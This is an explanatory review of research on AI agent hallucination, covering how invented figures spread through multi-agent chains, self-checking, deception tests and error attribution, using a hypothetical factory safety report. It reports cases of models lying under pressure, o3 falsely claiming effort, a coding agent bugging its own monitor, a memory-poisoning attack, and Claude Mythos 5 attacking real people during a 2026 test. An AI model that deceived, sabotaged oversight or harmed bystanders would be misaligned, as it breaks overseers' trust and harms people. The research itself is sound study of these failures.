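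Yu and colleagues therefore set out what a fair test would require. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that some specified intervention causes, and ΔF the change in factual reliability. The researchers choose in advance the smallest changes that would matter, δR and δF. The intervention has the harmful effect if both of these hold:

**ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF**

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two copies of one base model identically, except that one gets twice as much reinforcement learning. If that copy scores 10 points higher in reasoning and 4 points lower in factual accuracy, and both margins are 2 points, the result meets the condition, provided the statistical uncertainty is small enough. To test a change made when the model is used, such as turning on its reasoning mode, the developer must run the same trained model both times. Both kinds of test must also keep the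 questions and grading the same.

None of the 58 sources in Yu and colleagues' review passes, even when the requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty are dropped. Several come close, and how they fall short shows how the broader claim arises.

One of them compared 12 pairs of systems. All four reasoning models that first learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions. All three that had only reinforcement learning got worse on at least one set, and most of them got worse on both. Most models that learned by imitating another model also got worse on both. The training recipes also differed in their data, rewards and methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the declines.

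Another source compared the same Qwen3 model with thinking mode on and off. Overall accuracy rose with thinking on, but some correct answers became wrong. Those cases alone would seem to prove that thinking causes hallucination. The two modes also used different prompts and methods of generating text.

The experiments on refusals and invented tools are better controlled than most comparisons of finished products, because they follow a model through a particular kind of training. They support the claim that some ways of training a model to reason make it less willing to admit that it can't do something. But they don't measure factual accuracy, since they test whether a model refuses impossible maths problems or calls missing tools. Yu and colleagues rate the claim that rewards favour answering as reasonably well supported. They still want an experiment that randomly assigns different rewards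 to copies of the same base model, keeps everything else the same, and counts hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions.

### When a false statement is deception

If training rewards reports that pass, an agent that invents the 2024 rate could be doing any of several things, all of which would produce the same sentence in the report. It may have mistaken 4.2 for something it read. It may be writing what such reports usually contain, without distinguishing what it found from what it made up to fill a gap. Or it may have registered that the figure is missing and concealed this.

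Yu and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for cases with evidence that the model concealed or misrepresented something in pursuit of a goal. A false statement isn't enough, even if the model repeats it or contradicts itself. They want tests of whether the model had access to the truth and whether its statements change with its incentives.

A researcher could pause the Northgate agent's run just before it writes its report and ask a separate copy whether the files contain a 2024 rate. If the copy correctly answers no, the agent had access to the truth. The researcher could then continue the run in two versions, telling the agent in one that the manager accepts incomplete reports and in the other that the manager rejects them. If the invented rate appears only in the second version, it depends on the incentive. That still wouldn't prove deception, because the agent might read the stricter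 instruction as permission to estimate. The case for deception would be stronger if the agent also deleted a note about the missing rate.

The o3 conversations fall short of this standard. The model may have been unable to tell how it had produced a number, though it could perhaps have noticed that it had no code tool. In a separate case, o3 claimed that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The falsehood had no obvious purpose. A person given the same job might well have needed a weekend, so the model was probably imitating how people write about their work. But training may also have rewarded the habit of making such claims, if raters generally preferred replies that described a lot of effort.

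*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to testing for deception. It first uses neutral questions to establish what a model takes to be true. It then gives the model a reason to state something else, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient, and counts a lie when the statement contradicts the earlier answers. Honest mistakes don't count, because a model that is wrong in the same way both times hasn't lied. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many of the leading models of early 2025 often lied under pressure. Some of those lies may be closer to playing an assigned role than to a strategy of the model's own.

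*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to reward admissions. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message, called a "confession," after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them or took a shortcut. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the main answer's score, so a model that cheats on a task isn't penalized for admitting it.

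Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. The method makes violations easier to find afterwards but doesn't prevent them.

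A correct confession shows that the model could identify the problem when asked, but not that it had done so while writing the answer, so it can't prove an intention to deceive. The confession is also generated text, and its reward depends on a judge that can make mistakes. Hallucinations are harder to catch this way than disobeyed instructions, because a model can only report an error it can recognise. An agent that has stored the invented figure 4.2 as a number from Northgate's files could write an honest confession that leaves it out.

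## How one error spreads through later steps

Once the Northgate agent has stored the invented 2024 rate of 4.2, later steps can use it without inventing anything else. The 2025 rate was 3.1, so the agent writes that the rate fell by 1.1 accidents per 100 workers. Northgate has about 1,000 workers, so a spreadsheet converts this into 11 fewer accidents. If the company puts the average cost of an accident at $30,000, the saving is $330,000. The agent records that number in its notes, and a second agent reads them and recommends spending up to $330,000 on the same training course at Southgate.

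Every calculation after the first step is correct. The error has passed through the agent's context, a tool, its stored notes and another agent, and 4.2 doesn't appear in the recommendation.

The harm an error does depends on how later steps use it. If the true 2024 rate was 4.4, the report gets the size of the fall wrong but its direction right. *FinHopper* (2026), a test of financial agents, includes questions such as the share price of whichever company, Apple or Nvidia, had the higher net income. An agent that invents Apple's income gets the price wrong only if the invented number changes which company comes out ahead. Its answer can therefore be right by luck, even though its reasoning is invalid. *FinHopper* attributes 17% of failures to "hallucination propagation", in which one invented step invalidates the rest of the chain.

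An error can also remain in an agent's memory without affecting later steps. Yu and colleagues therefore count an error as having spread only once a later step depends on it.

### The arithmetic of long runs

If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error and the agent never repairs one, a 50-step run has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no errors and a 64% chance of containing at least one.

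Now suppose the agent can repair errors. Let e be the chance that a correct run goes wrong at a given step, r the chance that the agent repairs a standing error at a given step, and xₜ the chance that the run stands in error after t steps. Then:

**xₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₜ + e(1 − xₜ)**

The first term covers runs that were already wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers runs that have just gone wrong. If the run starts out correct, the solution is:

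**xₜ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ]**

With e = 2% and r = 10%, the run has about a 17% chance of being in error at step 50. It has a 64% chance of going wrong at some point by then, but it usually recovers. A longer run would hardly change the chance of being in error, because xₜ levels off at e/(e + r), which is one in six here. Either doubling the repair rate or halving the error rate would lower this level to one in eleven.

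The formula assumes that e and r stay the same throughout the run, but a model may make more mistakes once it has made one, and old errors may be harder to find than new ones. The formula also treats the whole run as either right or wrong, so a single repair fixes everything. In a real run, correcting 4.2 in the notes doesn't correct the $330,000 in someone else's recommendation.

The last of these has a large effect. Suppose the agent can repair an error only in the five steps after making it, with the same 10% chance at each step, because later steps show only numbers calculated from it. After that, the error is permanent:

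| Length of run | No repair | 10% chance of repair at every step | 10% chance for five steps, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 18% | 12% | 13% |
| 50 steps | 64% | 17% | 45% |
| 200 steps | 98% | 17% | 90% |

The percentages are the chance that the run is wrong at the end. The two kinds of repair look almost the same over ten steps, but over 200 steps one leaves most runs correct and the other leaves most wrong. A short test of an agent could easily fail to show the difference.

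### How one mistake leads to new ones

Early evidence that one error can lead to others came from chatbots. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions needed several steps of reasoning, but both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified it afterwards. For example, GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9,677 isn't prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers asked it separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it answered no.

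GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them in a new conversation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. This suggests that the models made the false claims to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge. But the correct response to these questions was always to reject the claim, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

Telling the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers. They made no errors on the senator questions, and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could identify as false when asked about it separately. In one of them, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then planned a route using the flight that didn't exist.

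*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that errors spread because models learn which pieces of text tend to go together. A mention of *The Lion King*, for instance, makes "Elton John" more likely. Similarly, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the wrong output. On this account, a model can repeat a mistake without being committed to its earlier answer.

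Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

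The researchers also scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This kept old errors from being counted again, but accuracy still fell as the run went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The histories were equally long, so the errors must have caused the extra drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

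Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in it rose. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in their context, including a pattern of mistakes.

Thinking before answering did solve the problem in this task. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

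That second explanation suggests that reasoning helps only when the model has the information it needs to redo the work. The words and the dictionary were still in the context, so a model could work out the total without trusting its earlier answers. But the Northgate agent can't work out the 2024 rate again, because the files never contained it. In the trading simulation, reasoning also didn't reliably stop agents from inheriting another agent's goal drift.

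Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three tests of agents, looking for earlier mistakes that seemed to have led to later ones. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. The researchers acknowledge that these are rough judgements. An agent may make the same mistake twice simply because it lacks the same knowledge both times, so the addition experiment is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

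Poor information can make models worse at repairing errors without causing more new ones. *MedBench v5* (2026), a set of medical tests, withheld or delayed information during a case. This barely changed how often three models made new unsupported claims, but it made them worse at stopping existing ones from spreading. In the formula, r fell while e stayed about the same. Contradictory information sometimes made the models more cautious, but it didn't reliably stop the spread.

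### When one agent's output is another's input

Many companies divide a job among several agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked whether the report was consistent. Each agent after the first saw only the text from the one before it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher agent's output, most of them 15–40% too high or too low.

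In the main example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer invents a cause for the rise, supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report.

The errors became harder to spot in later steps. When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, it found 72% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 51% in the finished report. Even at the first stage, models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, because a figure for a company's costs can be off by billions and still look plausible.

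In another experiment, Singh and Pawar compared different times for checking. An automatic check compared the numbers in the text with reference values:

| When the check ran | False figures left in the final report |
|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| After every agent, with corrections passed on | 16.2% |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the final check could only flag errors. No agent came after it to correct them, so the share of false figures could hardly fall. In their earlier experiment, a similar check recognised 67% of the planted errors in the finished report, so a final check that could send the report back for correction might have removed many of the errors.

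The evidence still supports checking early. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, before the analyst had used them. The second and third checks raised the total only to 76.9%.

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks can underestimate how many errors survive. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares of errors that the three checks missed, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, and predict that 10.6% will survive, but 23.1% got past all three. The prediction was too low because the checks weren't independent, and most errors that got past the first check also got past the other two.

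Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors shrank as they passed along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported content, and defined an amplification factor:

**A = score of the last answer / score of the first answer**

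If A is above 1, the problem grew along the chain. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so A was 0.64. In the two-agent chains, A was 0.84.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classed 35.2% of the changes as corrections and another 19.4% as weakening the false claim. The false claim survived in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%. Agents deleted the claim in 11.4%, which lowers the score without correcting anything. Average factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the lower score doesn't mean the final answers were more accurate overall.

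The fall in the score could reflect a difference between the models, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main three-agent chains and Llama 3 70B always came last. In a separate experiment that changed their order, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, depending on the order of the other two. The same model's score dropped by about a fifth, so later agents did seem to benefit from their position, though by less than the main result suggests.

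Agents in the two studies had very different chances to repair an error. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were familiar enough for a model to recognise many false claims. Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filings to consult and probably couldn't remember Boeing's exact costs. The Northgate agent that receives only "$330,000 saved" is in the same position as Singh and Pawar's later agents.

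### Summaries that change a decision

A chain of agents can also go wrong without any agent stating anything false. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini summarise 300 sections of company filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The summaries were about 4–5% as long as the originals. Two other models then judged whether each company's outlook was good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary.

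The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full text, which changed only 7.0% of the judgements for filings and 5.7% for calls. The researchers didn't test which version predicted the company's results better, so the changed judgements may not be worse. But a user who believes the decision rests on the full filing would be mistaken.

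Missing context explains part of the effect. Caveats, comparisons and similar details made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement, the model returned to its original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts.

Similarly, suppose Northgate's files note that the company stopped counting minor injuries in 2025. A summary could correctly report that the accident rate fell but leave out that note. The next agent would then have good reason to look for a safety improvement that never happened.

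### Why a second look can miss the error

An agent that checks its own work can miss an error if it checks against notes that contain the same error. If the Northgate agent checks its report against its notes, it will find that 4.2 − 3.1 is 1.1 and that 11 accidents at $30,000 each cost $330,000. The report passes because the check starts from the same false premise. Yu and colleagues make the same point about asking a model several times and comparing the answers. If five copies of the agent all read 4.2 in the notes, their agreement is not further evidence that 4.2 is correct.

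A little probability shows how much this matters. Let w be the chance that a figure is wrong before the check, m the chance that the check passes a wrong figure, and k the chance that it passes a right one. Then:

**P(wrong | passes) = wm / [wm + (1 − w)k]**

Suppose 20% of an agent's figures are wrong, and a check passes 95% of the correct ones. A self-check that relies on the same premise as the agent's original work might pass 90% of the wrong figures, so a figure that passes still has a 19% chance of being wrong. If a comparison with the original records passes only 10% of the wrong figures, that chance falls below 3%. Repeating the self-check won't help much, because it will tend to pass the same errors again.

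Models can also reject correct work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring problems and planning tasks, criticise its own solutions and try again. The self-criticism made the results worse in almost every case, largely because GPT-4 rejected too many correct solutions. When a reliable program checked the solutions instead, the results improved substantially.

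Most of that improvement remained when the researchers gave GPT-4 no feedback and just repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The main benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to keep, not from detailed criticism. This works for puzzles because a program can check whether a solution is correct, but no program can check an explanation of Northgate's accident rate that way.

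Models newer than GPT-4 also had trouble checking their own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better because it removed many of the old errors from view. But it would also hide details from the start of a job that an agent still needs.

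### When a correction doesn't fix the result

An agent can accept a correction and still deliver a bad result. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the checks caught 266 false figures and attached corrections for the next agent. In 87 of those cases (32.7%), the report omitted both the false figure and the correct one. The checks flagged a correct number only once.

The reports with fewer false figures scored lower on quality, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for those that had only a final check. The grading model assessed consistency and did not have the correct figures, so it could score a smooth report with a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

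Yu and colleagues give an example of how much of a solution may need correcting. A model had to find the remainder when 1,024 × 1,047 × 1,050 × 1,053 is divided by 33. It began by reducing each number to its own remainder, which is a valid method, but wrote that 1,024 leaves 29 when it leaves 1. It also got the other three remainders wrong, then multiplied all four and reached 27 instead of the correct answer, 3.

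To fix its working, the model has to correct all four remainders and then redo the multiplication. Changing 27 to 3 would fix only the answer. If the model changed just the first remainder, from 29 to 1, the other three would still be wrong, along with every product that used them.

At Northgate, correcting the rate from 4.2 to 4.4 means that the factory had 13 fewer accidents, not 11, and saved $390,000. If an agent changes only the rate, its report will contradict itself. If another agent has already used the old saving, that agent needs the correction too. A record of which results depend on which inputs would help, but ordinary notes rarely include one.

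Independent evidence gives an agent a reason to change its belief, but the agent still has to use that evidence well. Lee and colleagues had an agent compare two summaries of each document and check their differences against the original text. This lowered the share of changed judgements on filings from 31.5% to 19.5%. In early trials, letting the agent edit the summaries tended to remove useful context, so the researchers only let it choose between them. Better instructions for writing the summary lowered the share to 21.2% without any checking.

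### Whether long runs are bound to fail

Some researchers have argued that language models are fundamentally unsuited to long tasks because their errors compound. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a version of this argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on what came before.

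Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, the longest run it can complete with a success rate of s is roughly:

**H = ln s / ln p**

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time can complete tasks of about 34 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99% accuracy it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, even when scores on short tests seem to have stopped rising.

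The experiments support this up to a point. In 2025, the researchers tested how many additions models could do in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 corrected none of its mistakes, its result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. The rate may have been higher if it caught some mistakes while reasoning.

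Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most work, but newer agents have also completed long, more realistic jobs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two-thirds of the freelance software jobs in *SWE-Clar*, which would be very unlikely if it made errors at 2% of steps and every error caused the job to fail. Agents can also recover from errors they didn't make, as GPT-5.1 did when it took over a trading run in which another model had drifted.

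Other long tasks still go badly. Coding agents failed most of the 100-item collection tasks, though not necessarily because an error had spread.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that unchecked errors accumulate as limited or mixed. Their only direct evidence that agents reuse errors stored in memory comes from an attack in which researchers planted forged reasoning that the agent later used. The attack shows that stored errors can spread, but not how often they do in normal use.

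The claim that errors must compound assumes that agents never repair anything, so it fails as a general rule, though it may still describe some kinds of work fairly well. A programming agent that invents a function name usually gets an error message as soon as it runs the code, so it knows to look for a mistake and has a good idea of where. But the Northgate agent can subtract, multiply and write for another 50 steps without any sign that 4.2 is wrong. For that kind of error, r may be close to zero unless someone checks the original records.

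## Finding the cause of an error in a recorded run

Suppose someone checks the original records and finds no 2024 rate for Northgate. The trajectory shows that 4.2 first appeared in the agent's notes at step 3, but not why the agent wrote it. The agent could have copied the number from Southgate's file, filled the gap because its training rewarded complete reports, or lost track of its goal. Attribution means finding both the step and the reason, and a recorded run reveals much more about the step than about the reason.

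### Finding the responsible step

Liu, Yang and colleagues built *AgentHallu* to test whether language models can find the step. Let y(τ) be the answer that a trajectory τ ends with, and c the correct answer. For any step t, replace that step with a correct one and let the agent carry on from there, which produces a new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The responsible step is the earliest one whose replacement turns a wrong answer into the right one:

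**t₀ = min { t : y(τ) ≠ c and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = c }**

In one example, an agent matches the labels X, Y and Z with the wrong regions at step 1, passes them to a Python program and gets a wrong answer. Correcting the program's inputs later would also fix the answer, but step 1 counts as the cause under the rule because it comes first.

The rule can fail when a run contains two independent errors. If the Northgate agent wrote 4.2 and also used the wrong number of workers, correcting either error alone would leave the saving wrong, so no step would meet the condition. Reruns also vary, so after a correction at step 3 the agent might reach the right answer in six continuations out of ten, and the formula has no threshold for deciding whether that is enough.

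Ten annotators with training in AI produced the published labels by reading the trajectories, without rerunning them. They compared each run with the correct answer and traced any error back to its source. They also had worked solutions and suggested explanations from language models. Before discussion, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step caused it. On general-assistant tasks, they agreed on the step 69.2% of the time. The suggested explanations may have raised these figures by pointing different annotators to the same step.

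### How well models find it

*AgentHallu* contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop around a model. The trajectories average 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a hallucinated answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave 13 models each question and the full trajectory, but not the correct answer, and asked for the responsible step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best:

| Type of hallucination | Trajectories | Share of hallucinated runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro found the step |
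|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 15% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | 82 | 19% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | 118 | 27% | 64.4% |
| Wrong information from the user | 73 | 16% | 50.7% |
| Tool use | 103 | 23% | 14.6% |
| All types | 443 | 100% | 41.1% |

The researchers balanced the types on purpose, so the shares don't show how often each occurs in practice.

Guessing at random would find the right step 8.7% of the time. GPT-5 found it 32.7% of the time when it read the whole trajectory at once, and 42.7% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first hallucination. Reading step by step used more than three times as many tokens. When GPT-5 read whole trajectories, its accuracy fell from 40.3% for those of up to five steps to 23.9% for those of 11 or more.

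Models were worst at locating errors in tool use, averaging 11.6% across the five commercial models. Yet human annotators agreed on the step more often in tool tasks (85.4%) than in any other kind of task. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble keeping track of what each call has changed. Also, some of these errors are calls the agent should have made but didn't, so there is no false sentence to find.

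Even judging whether a run contained a hallucination was hard. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, while always answering "hallucinated" would have been right 64% of the time.

The way the researchers selected the trajectories makes these scores worse than they would be on ordinary runs. They removed runs that never produced an answer and runs with only one or two steps. They then had four models judge each remaining trajectory and dropped those on which all four agreed. At least one of the four was therefore wrong about each trajectory that remained, and all four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the 13 models tested. Most of the agents also ran on older models, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and only 55 trajectories came from GPT-5, the newest model used.

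### A record with five fields

Finding the step doesn't settle what to repair. Yu and colleagues propose a record with five questions about a run:

- **Unsupported premise.** Did the agent use a claim that it had no support for?
- **Invalid inference.** Did it draw a conclusion that doesn't follow?
- **Reuse.** Did later steps depend on a confirmed error?
- **Contradiction.** Does the final answer disagree with the visible reasoning?
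- **Unjustified action.** Did the agent break a rule, fixed in advance, about when to answer, check, ask or stop?

Each answer is yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" is needed because many companies hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary, so the trace may contain errors that the reader can't see.

One of their two worked cases is a puzzle about which of three statements are enough to identify a two-digit number. In steps 2 to 7, the model correctly works out that the first statement gives 43 when combined with either of the others. At step 8, it wrongly decides that the second and third statements are also enough together. Both establish only that the first digit is one larger than the second, which is also true of 21, 32 and 54. No later step uses this mistake. The model then picks a multiple-choice option that contradicts its correct results from steps 2 to 7.

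Someone looking for the first false statement would stop at step 8 and fix something that nothing else depended on. Correcting the answer instead requires comparing the chosen option with the earlier results. The same comparison would not reveal the error in the remainder calculation from the previous section, because there the answer agrees with the faulty working.

Here is the record for the puzzle and for four of the factory failures, assuming the manager had ruled that the report must contain nothing the files don't support:

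| Run | Unsupported premise | Invalid inference | Reuse | Contradiction | Unjustified action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit puzzle | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown, no rule given |
| Invents the 2024 rate | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses Southgate's rate for Northgate | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credits the course without evidence | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Polishes the report | No | No | No | No | No |

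The invented rate and the rate from the wrong factory get identical records, although they need different repairs. The polished report gets a clean record because the manager's rule covered only unsupported content. A rule that the report must also explain the change would catch it, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand. Yu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that missing knowledge, a bad inference, pressure from rewards and deliberate concealment can all produce the same record.

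People can fill in most of the fields fairly consistently. Two members of the researchers' laboratory independently labelled 48 reasoning traces, already divided into steps, and agreed on where the first error was in 41 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences, 0.86 for reuse and 1.0 for contradictions, though only four traces contained a contradiction. None of the traces included a rule about when to act, so the annotators always marked the last field unknown.

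The record also depends on how someone divides the trace into steps. If one step contains both a correct calculation and a wrong one, the error's location is less precise. Treating every step as dependent on the one before makes an isolated mistake look as if it affected later steps.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find the reason for an error, a researcher can save the Northgate run just before step 3, change one thing and let the agent continue. Because the agent's output varies, both the original and the changed version need many continuations. The effect of the change is:

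**effect = share with the error in the original − share with the error after the change**

If the agent invents a rate in 16 of 20 original continuations and in 3 of 20 after the change, the effect is 80% − 15% = 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points. If it invents a rate in 13 of 20 after the change, the effect is only 15 points, with a margin of about 27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

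The obvious first change is to supply the missing fact by adding a file with Northgate's true 2024 rate, 4.4. If the agent then uses 4.4, the missing rate contributed to the error, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the agent could have reported that the rate was missing. If the agent still writes 4.2, missing information doesn't explain the error, and the researcher needs to find out where the number comes from. To do that, the researcher can change Southgate's rate from 4.2 to 5.6. If 5.6 then appears in the notes for Northgate, the agent is copying from the wrong file. For a formula that the model should remember, the researcher can test whether the model knows it by asking for it in a separate conversation.

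A researcher can test whether the agent misread the task by restating it. Suppose the manager asked for a rate that excludes contractors, but the agent included them. The researcher adds a message that rewords the condition, such as "count only Northgate's own employees". If the error stops, the agent may have misunderstood the original wording. But the new message also repeats the condition closer to where the agent needs it, so the researcher should also try repeating the manager's original words at the same point. If that works just as well, the agent had probably lost track of the condition, not misunderstood it. The restatement mustn't add anything new. "Tell me if a figure is missing" clarifies the task, but it also permits the agent to leave a gap.

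The same two versions can help diagnose an error about the goal. If an agent has spent 40 steps cleaning a spreadsheet instead of doing the investigation its manager requested, the researcher can repeat the request word for word in one version and make it clearer in the other. If the exact repeat returns the agent to the investigation, it has probably drifted from its goal, since rereading the same words wouldn't normally correct a misunderstanding. If only the clearer request helps, the agent probably had the wrong aim from the start. If neither helps, it may still know the goal but not act on it, like the trading agents that named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks.

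Changing the incentive means telling the agent in one version that the manager accepts incomplete reports and in the other that the manager rejects them, as in the earlier test for deception. A difference between the versions would suggest that the incentive contributed to the error, but finding none wouldn't rule out training as a cause. A habit from training can persist whatever the prompt says, and models that were told about heavy penalties for wrong answers still guessed too often. Testing the effect of training requires changing the training, as Song and colleagues did when they added unanswerable problems.

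Two causes can also work together. Suppose the researcher tries every combination of two changes and gets these invented results:

| Share of runs with an invented rate | Manager rejects incomplete reports | Manager accepts incomplete reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 rate missing | 80% | 10% |
| 2024 rate supplied | 0% | 0% |

Starting from the top left, where the error rate was 80%, supplying the missing rate lowers errors by 80 percentage points and relaxing the requirement lowers them by 70. These effects add up to 150 points, more than the original error rate, so they can't be shares of the blame. The agent invents a rate mainly when the rate is missing and the requirement is in force, so changing either condition prevents most of the errors.

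### Telling confusion from a wrong aim

Safety researchers use the same logic when an agent does something alarming. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson describe a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or confused, or it might have made a mistake, and each explanation calls for a different response. They call investigating the cause "model incrimination". The conference paper *Model Incrimination* applies the idea in six test environments, arguing that alarming behaviour alone doesn't establish a bad aim.

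Aditya and Gerson read the reasoning traces to get ideas about the cause, then tested those ideas by changing the prompt or the files. In one test, Kimi K2.5, an open model, had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor a whole population, and the model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced this information with routine legal material, the model no longer added a warning in any run, which showed that the information about the client had triggered the warnings.

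The motive was harder to find. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35% and had about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original prompt but did once other reasons were gone, so testing each change only on the original prompt would have missed this effect.

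The recipient also mattered. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, but only 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A general commitment to exposing wrongdoing is unlikely to produce that pattern. The model's own explanations were a poor guide to the cause, because it gave many reasons at once and the one it gave most often didn't have the largest effect. Similarly, in Anthropic's automated investigations of model behaviour, a language model writes an explanation of each behaviour, but the evaluation relies only on the measured effects of editing the prompt.

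In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be deceptive. They concluded that it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history. That looks more like the copying seen in the trading simulation than a plan to deceive.

They also warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. Removing the troubling content from a legal document may also make the document shorter, duller or less obviously part of a test. With enough edits, almost any behaviour will disappear, so an edit is more convincing evidence if the researcher predicted its effect.

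The UK AI Security Institute used replays to investigate a more serious case. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and stated that these people were simulated. This was misconduct, not merely a hallucination, but the false statement again raised the question of whether the model acted because it was confused, in this case about who these people were. If it did, correcting the confusion should have stopped the attack.

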